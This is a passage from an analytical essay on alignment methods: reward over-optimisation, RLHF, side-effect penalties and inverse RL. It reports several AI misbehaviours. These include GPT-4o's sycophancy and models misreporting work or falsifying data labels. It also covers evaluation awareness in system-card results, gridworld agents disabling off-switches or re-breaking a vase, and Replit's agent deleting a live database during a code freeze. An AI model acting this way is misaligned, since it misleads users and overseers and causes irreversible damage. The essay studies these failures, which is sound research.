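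Over-optimisation persists even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Better reward models have not solved the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work on reward models that reason before they judge. These models beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a language model trained against them.

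A developer could avoid the harm by stopping at the peak, but real training has no gold score to show where the peak is. The formulas would help if they could predict the peak from the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's group varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for its effect, and that later researchers have often taken the reward model as given instead of studying how much optimisation its data can support.

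### When people choose the wrong thing

Gao's experiments left out the other gap, between what people choose and what they want, because they defined the gold model's choices as correct. Two later cases show how large that gap can be.

The first is the Anthropic dataset that Chehbouni and colleagues audited. For its "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then marked which of two answers was more harmful. The auditors read about 4,200 conversations containing the answer judged less harmful. The model refused properly or explained why the subject was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In another 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful but less so than the alternative.

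This happens because the reward model is trained on comparisons. When both answers are bad, it learns which is worse but not how bad they both are. Training on these choices still favors better answers, and a model might learn to do better than anything in the data. But the auditors worry that it could equally learn to be safe by being useless. Their categories are also stricter than the question put to the crowdworkers, who were asked only which answer was worse.

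The second case involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

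OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains these models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy.

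The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No release evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

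The episode is an imperfect test of the 2017 method. A thumbs-up is a rating, closer to the scores in TAMER than to a comparison, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it produced the primary signal that had been working. Its account is also an early assessment of several changes made together. But the trial users liked the new model, and they judged it directly, with no reward model in between. A perfect reward model trained on their preferences would have made the same mistake. This problem matters more than over-optimisation for the third meaning of success, because better reward models can't fix it. The episode also shows why adoption is weak evidence of a solution, since the update passed the developer's own tests.

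### Deception, sycophancy and reward hacking in 2026

Newer models do better on these measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but rates the model's alignment below that of Anthropic's more capable recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims of checks that were never done, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool they needed was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often.

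OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions with each model and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised lower-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, and fewer of Astra's were for deception and reward hacking. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100.

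Apollo puts little weight on its low figures because it had only three days for testing and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down once models could manipulate the measure, which the models of the time could not do. Awareness of a test makes good behaviour during that test harder to interpret, though awareness alone isn't manipulation.

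It is also unclear how much preference-based reinforcement learning contributed to this progress. OpenAI credits Astra's progress to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, and does not isolate the effect of human preferences. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions whether the progress is real, because OpenAI released Sol and Astra less than two months apart and plausibly trained them in similar ways. The claim about similar training is a guess, since OpenAI has not described the training in full.

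A model can misbehave less often than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that the alignment risk from that model is very low, but higher than for the company's models before Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz attributes this to alignment techniques improving more slowly than capabilities. If he is right, the problem that preference-based training was meant to help with is growing even as the training improves.

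### Christiano's defence

Christiano writes that he had expected simple versions of the approach to run into trouble and possibly prove unworkable. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions. A model might also behave well until it can do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as using AI systems to help people with these evaluations, but all of them involved learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version was impractical, so they took no interest in what might later go wrong with it.

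On this account, the Atari experiments were meant to remove an obstacle to work on harder alignment problems. Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on those problems until they have built the basic solution, because before then they can't observe the problems or test their predictions about them. He also thought that much of the earlier alignment research was needed only if RLHF required too much human feedback to be practical, so finding out whether it did would show where to direct effort. He considered using only simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

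Christiano discusses at most length the objection that RLHF makes AI more useful and so brings dangerous systems closer. A more relevant objection here is that RLHF might hide problems by training models to avoid behavior that looks bad while leaving bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He adds that without RLHF, developers would try other superficial fixes first.

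The record supports much of this defence. Gao's group could measure over-optimisation because they could take their set-up and gold model from InstructGPT. The sycophantic GPT-4o gave OpenAI a real failure to study and a reason to test for sycophancy before release. But the defence depends on models behaving in the laboratory as they do elsewhere, and Apollo's results make that less certain than it was in 2023.

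Christiano's defence also openly sets a lower standard than solving alignment. He asks readers to reject any "vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and to judge each piece of research by whether it helps with an important failure. He can fairly claim that he didn't invent this standard after the fact, since the 2017 paper promised only a step towards a solution.

### What this does to the second premise

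If success means adoption, the premise is true, but the argument then supports at most a conclusion about which toy methods developers are likely to adopt. If success means usefulness, the premise is also true, though there is some doubt about how much RLHF improves on good imitation.

If success means solving the original problem, the premise is only partly true. People can now teach a model goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, which was the immediate aim in 2017. But they can't yet be sure that a model has learned what they wanted rather than what they happened to approve of, and that concern made the aim worth pursuing.

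Comparisons between preference-based reinforcement learning and side-effect penalties often apply a different standard to each. They count preference-based training as a success because developers use it, and side-effect penalties as a failure because they haven't solved the problem of side effects. Preference-based training is clearly ahead on adoption, but neither method has solved its problem, although preference-based training has been tested far more. If preference-based training gets credit for making later problems easier to study, then Krakovna's claim that work on penalties clarified useful concepts should be considered on the same terms.

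## Side-effect penalties: tested and failed, or never tested at scale

The argument's third premise is that developers tried the other methods and the methods failed. "Failed" could mean that a frontier model trained with a side-effect penalty did worse than one trained another way, or that researchers tried penalties on problems of moderate size and then gave up on them. People also use the word loosely for methods that nobody has tried on a frontier model.

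Side-effect penalties appear to be untested at scale. Researchers tried them in gridworlds and then in SafeLife, a much larger environment, with mostly encouraging results. Several of the main researchers then moved to other subjects. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model with one, although companies disclose too little about their training to rule it out. The third premise therefore does not appear to hold for side-effect penalties. Researchers may have had good reasons for stopping where they did, but judging those reasons requires knowing how the penalties work.

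### What the penalties measure

All the penalties share one form:

R′ = R − λ × D

R is the task reward and D is the deviation, a measure of how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline. The weight λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. The designer has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight, but doesn't have to list the things the agent should leave alone.

The main attraction of side-effect penalties is that a general preference for low impact might be easier to capture than human values, which are complicated. Krakovna made this argument to AXRP and called the approach "minimalistic value alignment." She added that many imagined catastrophes are side effects. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclips. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post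 on DeepMind's safety research blog, similarly argues that guaranteeing an agent learns the right goal may be hard, but that preserving its ability to pursue the right goal later may be more feasible.

The simplest deviation measure counts how much of the world has changed, but it treats all changes alike. Pushing a box across an open floor may move it the same distance as wedging it into a corner, even though the agent can undo only the first move.

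Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by counting lost possibilities:

D = (1/N) × Σ max(0, reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x))

The sum covers all N possible world states x. Reach(now, x) measures how easily the agent can get from the present state to x, and reach(baseline, x) measures how easily it could have got there from the baseline. In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get to x and 0 if it can't. Discounted versions give a lower value to states that take longer to reach. The formula replaces any gain with zero, so only losses count.

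In the earlier example of the room with a vase in the middle, the agent can be on the left or the right, and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. The agent starts on the left with the vase whole. It earns 1 for taking the direct route to the right, which breaks the vase, and 0.9 for going round the vase, which takes longer. If the agent had done nothing, all four states would still be reachable. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so D is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent goes round, D is 0.

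If the designer applies the penalty once, on arrival, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.5λ and the detour is worth 0.9. When λ is 0.1, the direct route is worth 0.95, so the agent takes it and breaks the vase. When λ is above 0.2, the agent takes the detour.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, develops a different measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). In addition to the real task, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

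D = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it started by taking action a in state s. The agent never pursues these goals, which serve only to measure what it could still do.

In the vase example, suppose one auxiliary goal requires a whole vase and the other requires the agent to be on the left. Doing nothing leaves each goal worth 10. Taking the direct route cuts the vase goal to 0 and the position goal to 9, because the agent would have to walk back. The average change is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Going round leaves the vase goal at 10 and cuts the position goal to 9, for an average change of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and the detour is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the agent goes round. But when λ is above 1.8, even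 the detour has a negative value, and the agent does best by staying where it is.

Surprisingly, AUP's auxiliary goals can be random. Turner's explanation is that destructive actions interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, so it probably also interferes with what the designer wanted. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals is likely to stay able to pursue the correct one. AUP protects the agent's own options, unlike later work that trains agents to empower people. Relative reachability is a special case of the idea behind AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state of the world.

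### Baselines and bad incentives

Choosing the baseline turned out to be hard. If it is the agent's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It may even try to stop other people from changing things.

Researchers can instead measure side effects against the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Turner considers a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt that is about to destroy it. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

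AUP's baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that step on. The robot is penalized once for saving the vase and has no reason to destroy it later. But *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives an example where this baseline also fails. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing from now on means taking its hands off the wheel. An agent that stays close to that baseline may treat letting the car crash as the least disruptive option.

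Penalizing gains in ability as well as losses gives an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. An agent that is about to be switched off would gain a great deal of ability to pursue its auxiliary goals by disabling the switch. AUP penalizes that gain, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses.

### The gridworld tests

Turner compared these choices in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent could reach a goal square but might cause damage or interfere along the way by pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person who walks back and forth, disabling an off-switch, or blocking a pallet moving toward someone. The fifth was the vase on the conveyor belt. An agent earned 1 for completing the task, and Turner deducted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect. By default, AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

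| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP without planning | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
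| AUP, counting losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only losses, and the vase test because of its baseline. According to Turner, it would have passed all five tests if it had used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about those two design choices than about which penalty is better.

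The agent that passed every test looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment, an advantage no real system has. Without planning, AUP failed the off-switch test because its penalty was too small. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step still leaves 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and being switched off is about 250. The penalty reaches that full amount only if the agent looks far enough ahead to see the shutdown.

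The penalty weight, λ, also had to be set correctly. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. Turner had scaled the penalty so that losing all of them subtracted exactly λ from the reward, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ for finishing the task. When λ was above 1, this was negative, and the agent never finished.

In the box environment, five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to include a useful one. This was better than expected. If people's real goals were unrelated to randomly chosen ones, a designer would need an enormous number of auxiliary goals to find one that was useful.

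### SafeLife

Each gridworld had dozens of states and one side effect that the researchers had put there. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to be less predictable. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread, so removing one cell can change a large area several steps later.

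The agent moves through this grid and earns points for creating living cells in blue squares or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells at the end of the agent's run with those that would have been there if it had never acted. They measure how far the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. They insist that nobody train on this measure or specifically penalise damage to green cells, because they want agents to learn to be careful without knowing what the test will check.

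Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn a separate value for each, so they had to change how AUP obtained its auxiliary goals. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which they had not chosen to represent anything about green cells, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. Finally, it trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while the weight on the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

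"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" compared attainable utility preservation (AUP) with an agent trained by PPO on the task reward alone. Ziegler and colleagues used the same algorithm for language models. The paper also tested a simple penalty on every grid cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Simple penalty |
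|---|---|---|---|
| Fill blue squares, easy version (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Fill blue squares with more green cells nearby (append-still) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Fill blue squares while new yellow cells appear at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

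AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward than PPO. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may be true of the best possible agents but not of agents that are still learning. They think the penalty might happen to guide learning in a useful direction, but they couldn't explain why it would.

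The simple penalty is competitive with AUP on the first three tasks. Almost nothing there moves unless the agent moves it, so counting changed cells is close to counting damaged green ones. AUP's advantage is that it lets the agent make changes it can reverse, such as moving a crate and putting it back. This advantage mattered most on the last task, where the world kept changing by itself and the simple penalty made the agent wander erratically.

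These results are less secure than they look. Turner and colleagues scored each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, although SafeLife can generate unlimited new ones. They had also tuned AUP's settings on the easy version of the blue-square task, where it had its best side-effect result. In separate runs on that task, with the same settings but different levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's. The researchers' data suggest that AUP is sensitive to the choice of levels.

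The same runs also provide some evidence that the method generalises. Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels, up to a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but at each number even AUP's worst configuration caused fewer than PPO did.

Two other findings from these runs make it harder to predict how AUP would behave in a larger system. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked poorly, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight, as the vase example would suggest. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

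SafeLife was a test of moderate size. A typical run lasted five million steps, a tenth as long as the 2017 Atari runs, and took AUP about eight hours on one graphics processor. Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected AUP to "continue to scale to useful applications". Christiano and colleagues had made a similar forecast for preference-based reinforcement learning three years earlier. Both groups had promising results and expected more, so an observer could not have predicted from their optimism which method would reach frontier models.

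### The distance from SafeLife to a language model

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues moved preference-based reinforcement learning from games to text. They could keep most of the procedure because a person can compare two pieces of text as easily as two video clips. A side-effect penalty depends on more features of its environment, and a language model doesn't readily provide them.

A side-effect penalty needs an action that counts as doing nothing. In SafeLife, this is a move that leaves the grid alone. For a chatbot, it could be silence, a refusal or a request for more information, and each of these affects the user differently. If an agent working on a company's software has moved half the records from an old database to a new one, stopping there may be the most damaging thing it can do. Turner and colleagues noted in 2020 that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

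AUP also requires estimates of how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals. The SafeLife agent learned these from more than a million steps of practice unrelated to its task. An agent with an email account can't practise by sending random messages to real people. Developers already train agents in copies of real software and could build artificial offices for this purpose, so the obstacle is partly cost. But the estimates also have to be accurate. Turner and colleagues found that more complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and the off-switch test shows how wrong the penalty can be when an agent sees only one step ahead.

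Perhaps the hardest requirement is a description of the state of the world. In SafeLife this is a list of cells, but for a language-model agent it might include server files the agent has never opened and the beliefs of everyone who reads its messages. Relative reachability is affected most, because calculating it directly means considering every pair of states, and a billion states make a billion billion pairs. Wainwright and Eckersley add that in an environment with random events almost every state is new, so asking whether the agent can return to an earlier one hardly helps. AUP avoids comparing all pairs of states, but as of 2020 nobody had evaluated it in environments that the agent can only partly observe.

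Even a complete description wouldn't show which changes matter. A contributor to a 2019 forum discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, objected that an agent that minimises side effects will also minimise good ones. For example, AUP may penalise an assistant for fixing a billing error it found during another task. Designers can exempt good changes only by telling the agent which ones are good, and side-effect penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

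These are reasons to expect difficulty, but nobody has reported trying the experiment on a frontier model, so we don't know how severe the difficulty would be. A rough penalty with a poor baseline might still prevent some damage, as a single meaningless auxiliary goal did in SafeLife.

### A penalty that did transfer

The KL penalty in RLHF has the same general form as a side-effect penalty, so that form alone can't explain why side-effect penalties didn't reach frontier models.

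The KL penalty is much easier to calculate. Its baseline is a network the developer has kept, and it measures deviation by comparing two probabilities that the networks calculate anyway. The developer doesn't need a model of the world or an action that means doing nothing.

But the KL penalty can't replace a side-effect penalty, because it measures only what the model writes. If an agent writes a command that deletes a folder, and the original model would have written it with the same probability, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The penalty is therefore 0, even if the folder held the only copy of someone's work. If training has made a harmless rhyming reply 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty with β at 0.1 is 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.7.

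The KL penalty therefore should not be counted as a side-effect penalty that reached frontier models. Its adoption shows only that developers will accept a penalty for departing from a baseline when the baseline is easy to compute and the penalty helps produce the text they want.

### Why the researchers stopped

Turner (2022), who invented AUP, gives the most direct verdict on it in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, calling it "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities). He writes that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier, and that he stayed with problems that had clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He is still pleased that a single random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment.

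Turner's judgment deserves weight, since few people knew AUP better and he had every reason to want it to succeed. But he doesn't base it on an experiment in which AUP failed. After becoming interested in a new theory of how human values form, he noticed that he had also become more pessimistic about several older approaches, including AUP, even though the theory gave him no specific objections to them. He explains that he had been clinging to the thought that the older ideas might work, and could admit his doubts once he had another reason for hope. His account is honest, but it is weak evidence about what a penalty would do in a frontier model.

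Another researcher who had worked on impact measures replied to the post that they had also moved on, and agreed that the measures are "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)". In this field, "deconfusion" means replacing vague ideas with clear ones. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* had already argued that the research might help in this way, by separating impact from related concepts such as safe shutdown and corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction).

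Writing down the penalties exposed problems that hadn't been obvious. An agent might save a vase and then destroy it to lower its penalty, and a penalty that ignored gains would leave it free to disable an off-switch. The work also led Turner to a theory of power-seeking. In his dissertation he proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown.

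Turner and the researcher who replied to him disagreed about how much this theory is worth. Turner doubted that anyone would ever say alignment had been solved thanks to his work on power-seeking, but the other researcher thought this quite plausible. That researcher had often sent colleagues at DeepMind to Turner's paper on the theory, because reinforcement learning researchers take a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. Clearer concepts are a real result, but they fall far short of the goal of the early papers, and they are easier to claim after the fact than a reduction in damage.

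Researchers also left this work partly because the field shifted to language models. Side-effect penalties were designed for agents that learn from reward alone, and such an agent learns that a vase matters only if the reward reflects it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about vases and is unlikely to treat a request to clean the room as permission to break one, so part of the original problem became less pressing before anyone solved it.

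### Agents with real tools

Another part of the problem came back when developers let language models run commands, edit files and send messages. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions to leave things as they were. The agent was capable of understanding those instructions, so knowing what people would object to is evidently not enough to prevent irreversible damage.

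Replit responded by separating the databases that agents work on from the live ones. This limits side effects without measuring them, and it works no matter how the developer trained the agent. It also stops the agent from making changes to live data that the user wants, so someone eventually has to give it more access.

Developers also test agents for destructive actions, such as deleting files or overwriting a user's work, and for actions outside the assigned task. They then train the agents to avoid the kinds of damage they find. Krakovna, who first developed her side-effect penalties in gridworlds, now works on testing whether DeepMind's Gemini models will scheme. She wants these tests to be realistic and to give the model an opportunity to misbehave. She and her colleagues run theirs in Google's internal codebases.

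Unlike AUP, tests for destructive actions check whether the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it and serious if they didn't, but a general penalty would apply in both cases. The designers of impact measures tried to do without knowledge of what people want because it was hard to give to an agent in 2018. Language models now have a good deal of it. The drawback of this approach is that developers mostly train against the kinds of damage they have thought of, and side effects are a problem because there are so many of them.

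Other researchers train agents to predict what a tool or a click will change before they act. This addresses one of the limitations that kept AUP in small environments, since the agent that passed all five of Turner's tests relied on a perfect model of its actions' effects. A learned model will make mistakes, but it could at least help an agent recognize that a command can't be undone. In 2026 researchers also adapted AUP's penalty for agents built on language models.

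## Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games as further cases

The third premise also implies that developers tried inverse RL and assistance games and that both failed, which is wrong for inverse RL. Since 2024 several groups have trained language models with it, and on some tasks it did as well as training with automatic checks, although the models were well below frontier size. Assistance games were limited to very small environments until 2025, when one group got them to work in Minecraft, and nobody is known to have trained a frontier model with one.

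### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell set out the problem of inverse RL in 2000. The task is to find a reward function under which an expert's observed behaviour is the best possible, given knowledge of how the environment works. This is difficult because many reward functions qualify.

Suppose a woman can be in room A or room B, and each minute she can stay or switch. She always goes to B and stays there. A reward of 1 for each minute in B and 0 for each minute in A explains this, and so do rewards of 100 and 99. A reward of 0 in both rooms also fits, because then everything she could do is equally good. Any reward function fits as long as B is worth at least as much as A.

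The choice of reward matters when an agent uses it somewhere new. Rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A fit her behaviour, but so do rewards of −1 for B and −2 for A. If the agent finds a door to the outside, where every minute is worth 0, it will stay in B under the first pair of rewards and leave under the second.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues removed some of this freedom with the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes don't. In the form given by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, the probability of action a in state s is

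π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and V(s) is the value of the state, much as in COACH, though both now include a bonus for varied behaviour. V(s) is set so that the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how random the person's choices are. If β is 1, and switching to B has value 2 while staying in A has value 1, she switches with probability 73%. The Bradley-Terry formula gave the same figure for two clips with totals of 2 and 1, because it has the same form.

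A reward of 0 everywhere now predicts that she would switch only half the time, so her consistency is evidence against it. Other ambiguities remain. Doubling β and all the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same under the model as one who cares little but chooses carefully. Li and colleagues also point out that behaviour determines the reward only up to "potential-based shaping", which adds a bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty for leaving it. Over a complete path these cancel, except for the penalty for leaving the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

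*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) identifies a more serious problem. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. The woman may want to be in B and plan perfectly. She may want to be in A and always choose the worst action available, or she may want nothing and go to B out of habit. These explanations all predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

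Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't identify a person's values just by picking the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person is a perfect planner whose only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. An accurate account of someone's values and typical mistakes will probably be longer. To separate values from errors, the observer has to make an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and can't get that assumption from the behaviour itself.

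This result can't explain why developers adopted preference-based training instead, because that method has the same ambiguity. Choosing between two video clips is also behaviour, and the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that errors are random. When trial users preferred the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, nobody could tell from their choices whether they valued flattery or had made a mistake. The ambiguity also does less harm when the aim is to produce good answers of a familiar kind, since any reward that leads a model to reproduce the expert's answers is good enough.

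### Inverse RL on language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues objected that inverse RL needs demonstrations, so it isn't directly applicable to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Language weakens this objection, because people can write good answers to many questions. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) adds that language is a convenient environment for inverse RL, which generally has to try out behaviour to see what follows. When a language model chooses a token (a word or part of a word), the developer already knows what will follow, because the token is just added to the text.

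In a formal sense, developers have been using inverse RL all along. Li and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method called inverse Q-learning. With β at 1, taking logarithms in the maximum-entropy formula gives log π = Q − V. The value of choosing a token is its reward r plus the value of the longer text, so

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(after) − V(before)

The two V terms are a form of shaping and don't affect which policy is best. A fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for each token.

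The researchers subtract from this reward the log-probability that the same model assigned halfway through its fine-tuning. Otherwise, every extra token would lower the total and the shortest answer would score highest. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for 5 hours of overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the recovered reward was low at the wrong digit. They then used rewards of this kind to further train four fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the models scored higher on instruction-following tests than they had before this training.

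Researchers at Google DeepMind had already compared fuller versions of inverse RL with fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used T5 and PaLM 2 models, with experiments ranging from 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Their loss for each token is

loss = −log π(a|s) + λ × [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

Here s′ is the text after the token, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. When λ is 0, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward the model implies for the token, so a larger λ keeps these rewards small and ties each choice more closely to what comes after it.

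The gains in summarising, mathematics and translation were small, but the models' outputs became more varied. On the smallest T5 model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Generating fresh text during training, which some versions require, added another 443 milliseconds. An adversarial version, in which a second network learns to tell the model's text from the expert's, was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Barnes and colleagues on massively scalable inverse RL in Google Maps, a large application outside language.

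Later groups returned to the adversarial version, this time with models that reason before they answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained one model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question. The critic is shown this answer next to an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward when it picks correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic picks wrongly. A tie earns each of them part of the reward, which keeps training stable once the two answers are equally good and the critic could only guess. On mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Removing any one of five components, including the tie, lowered this to between 35.4% and 39.4%.

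Other designs differ mainly in what data the critic is given. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) gives its critic experts' written reasoning, along with corrupted copies as bad examples. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses only final answers. Its critic is a separate model, which can be larger than the one being trained. The reward is the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer comes from the reference set.

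Cai et al. and Bou et al. both included tasks that a program can check, so they could compare the learned reward with the real one. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Inverse RL | Automatic checks as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems (Cai and colleagues, 7 billion parameters) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
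| Multiply four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues, judge of 4 billion) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Write code that reaches a target number (Bou and colleagues, judge of 32 billion) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Work out a molecule's formula (Bou and colleagues, judge of 32 billion) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

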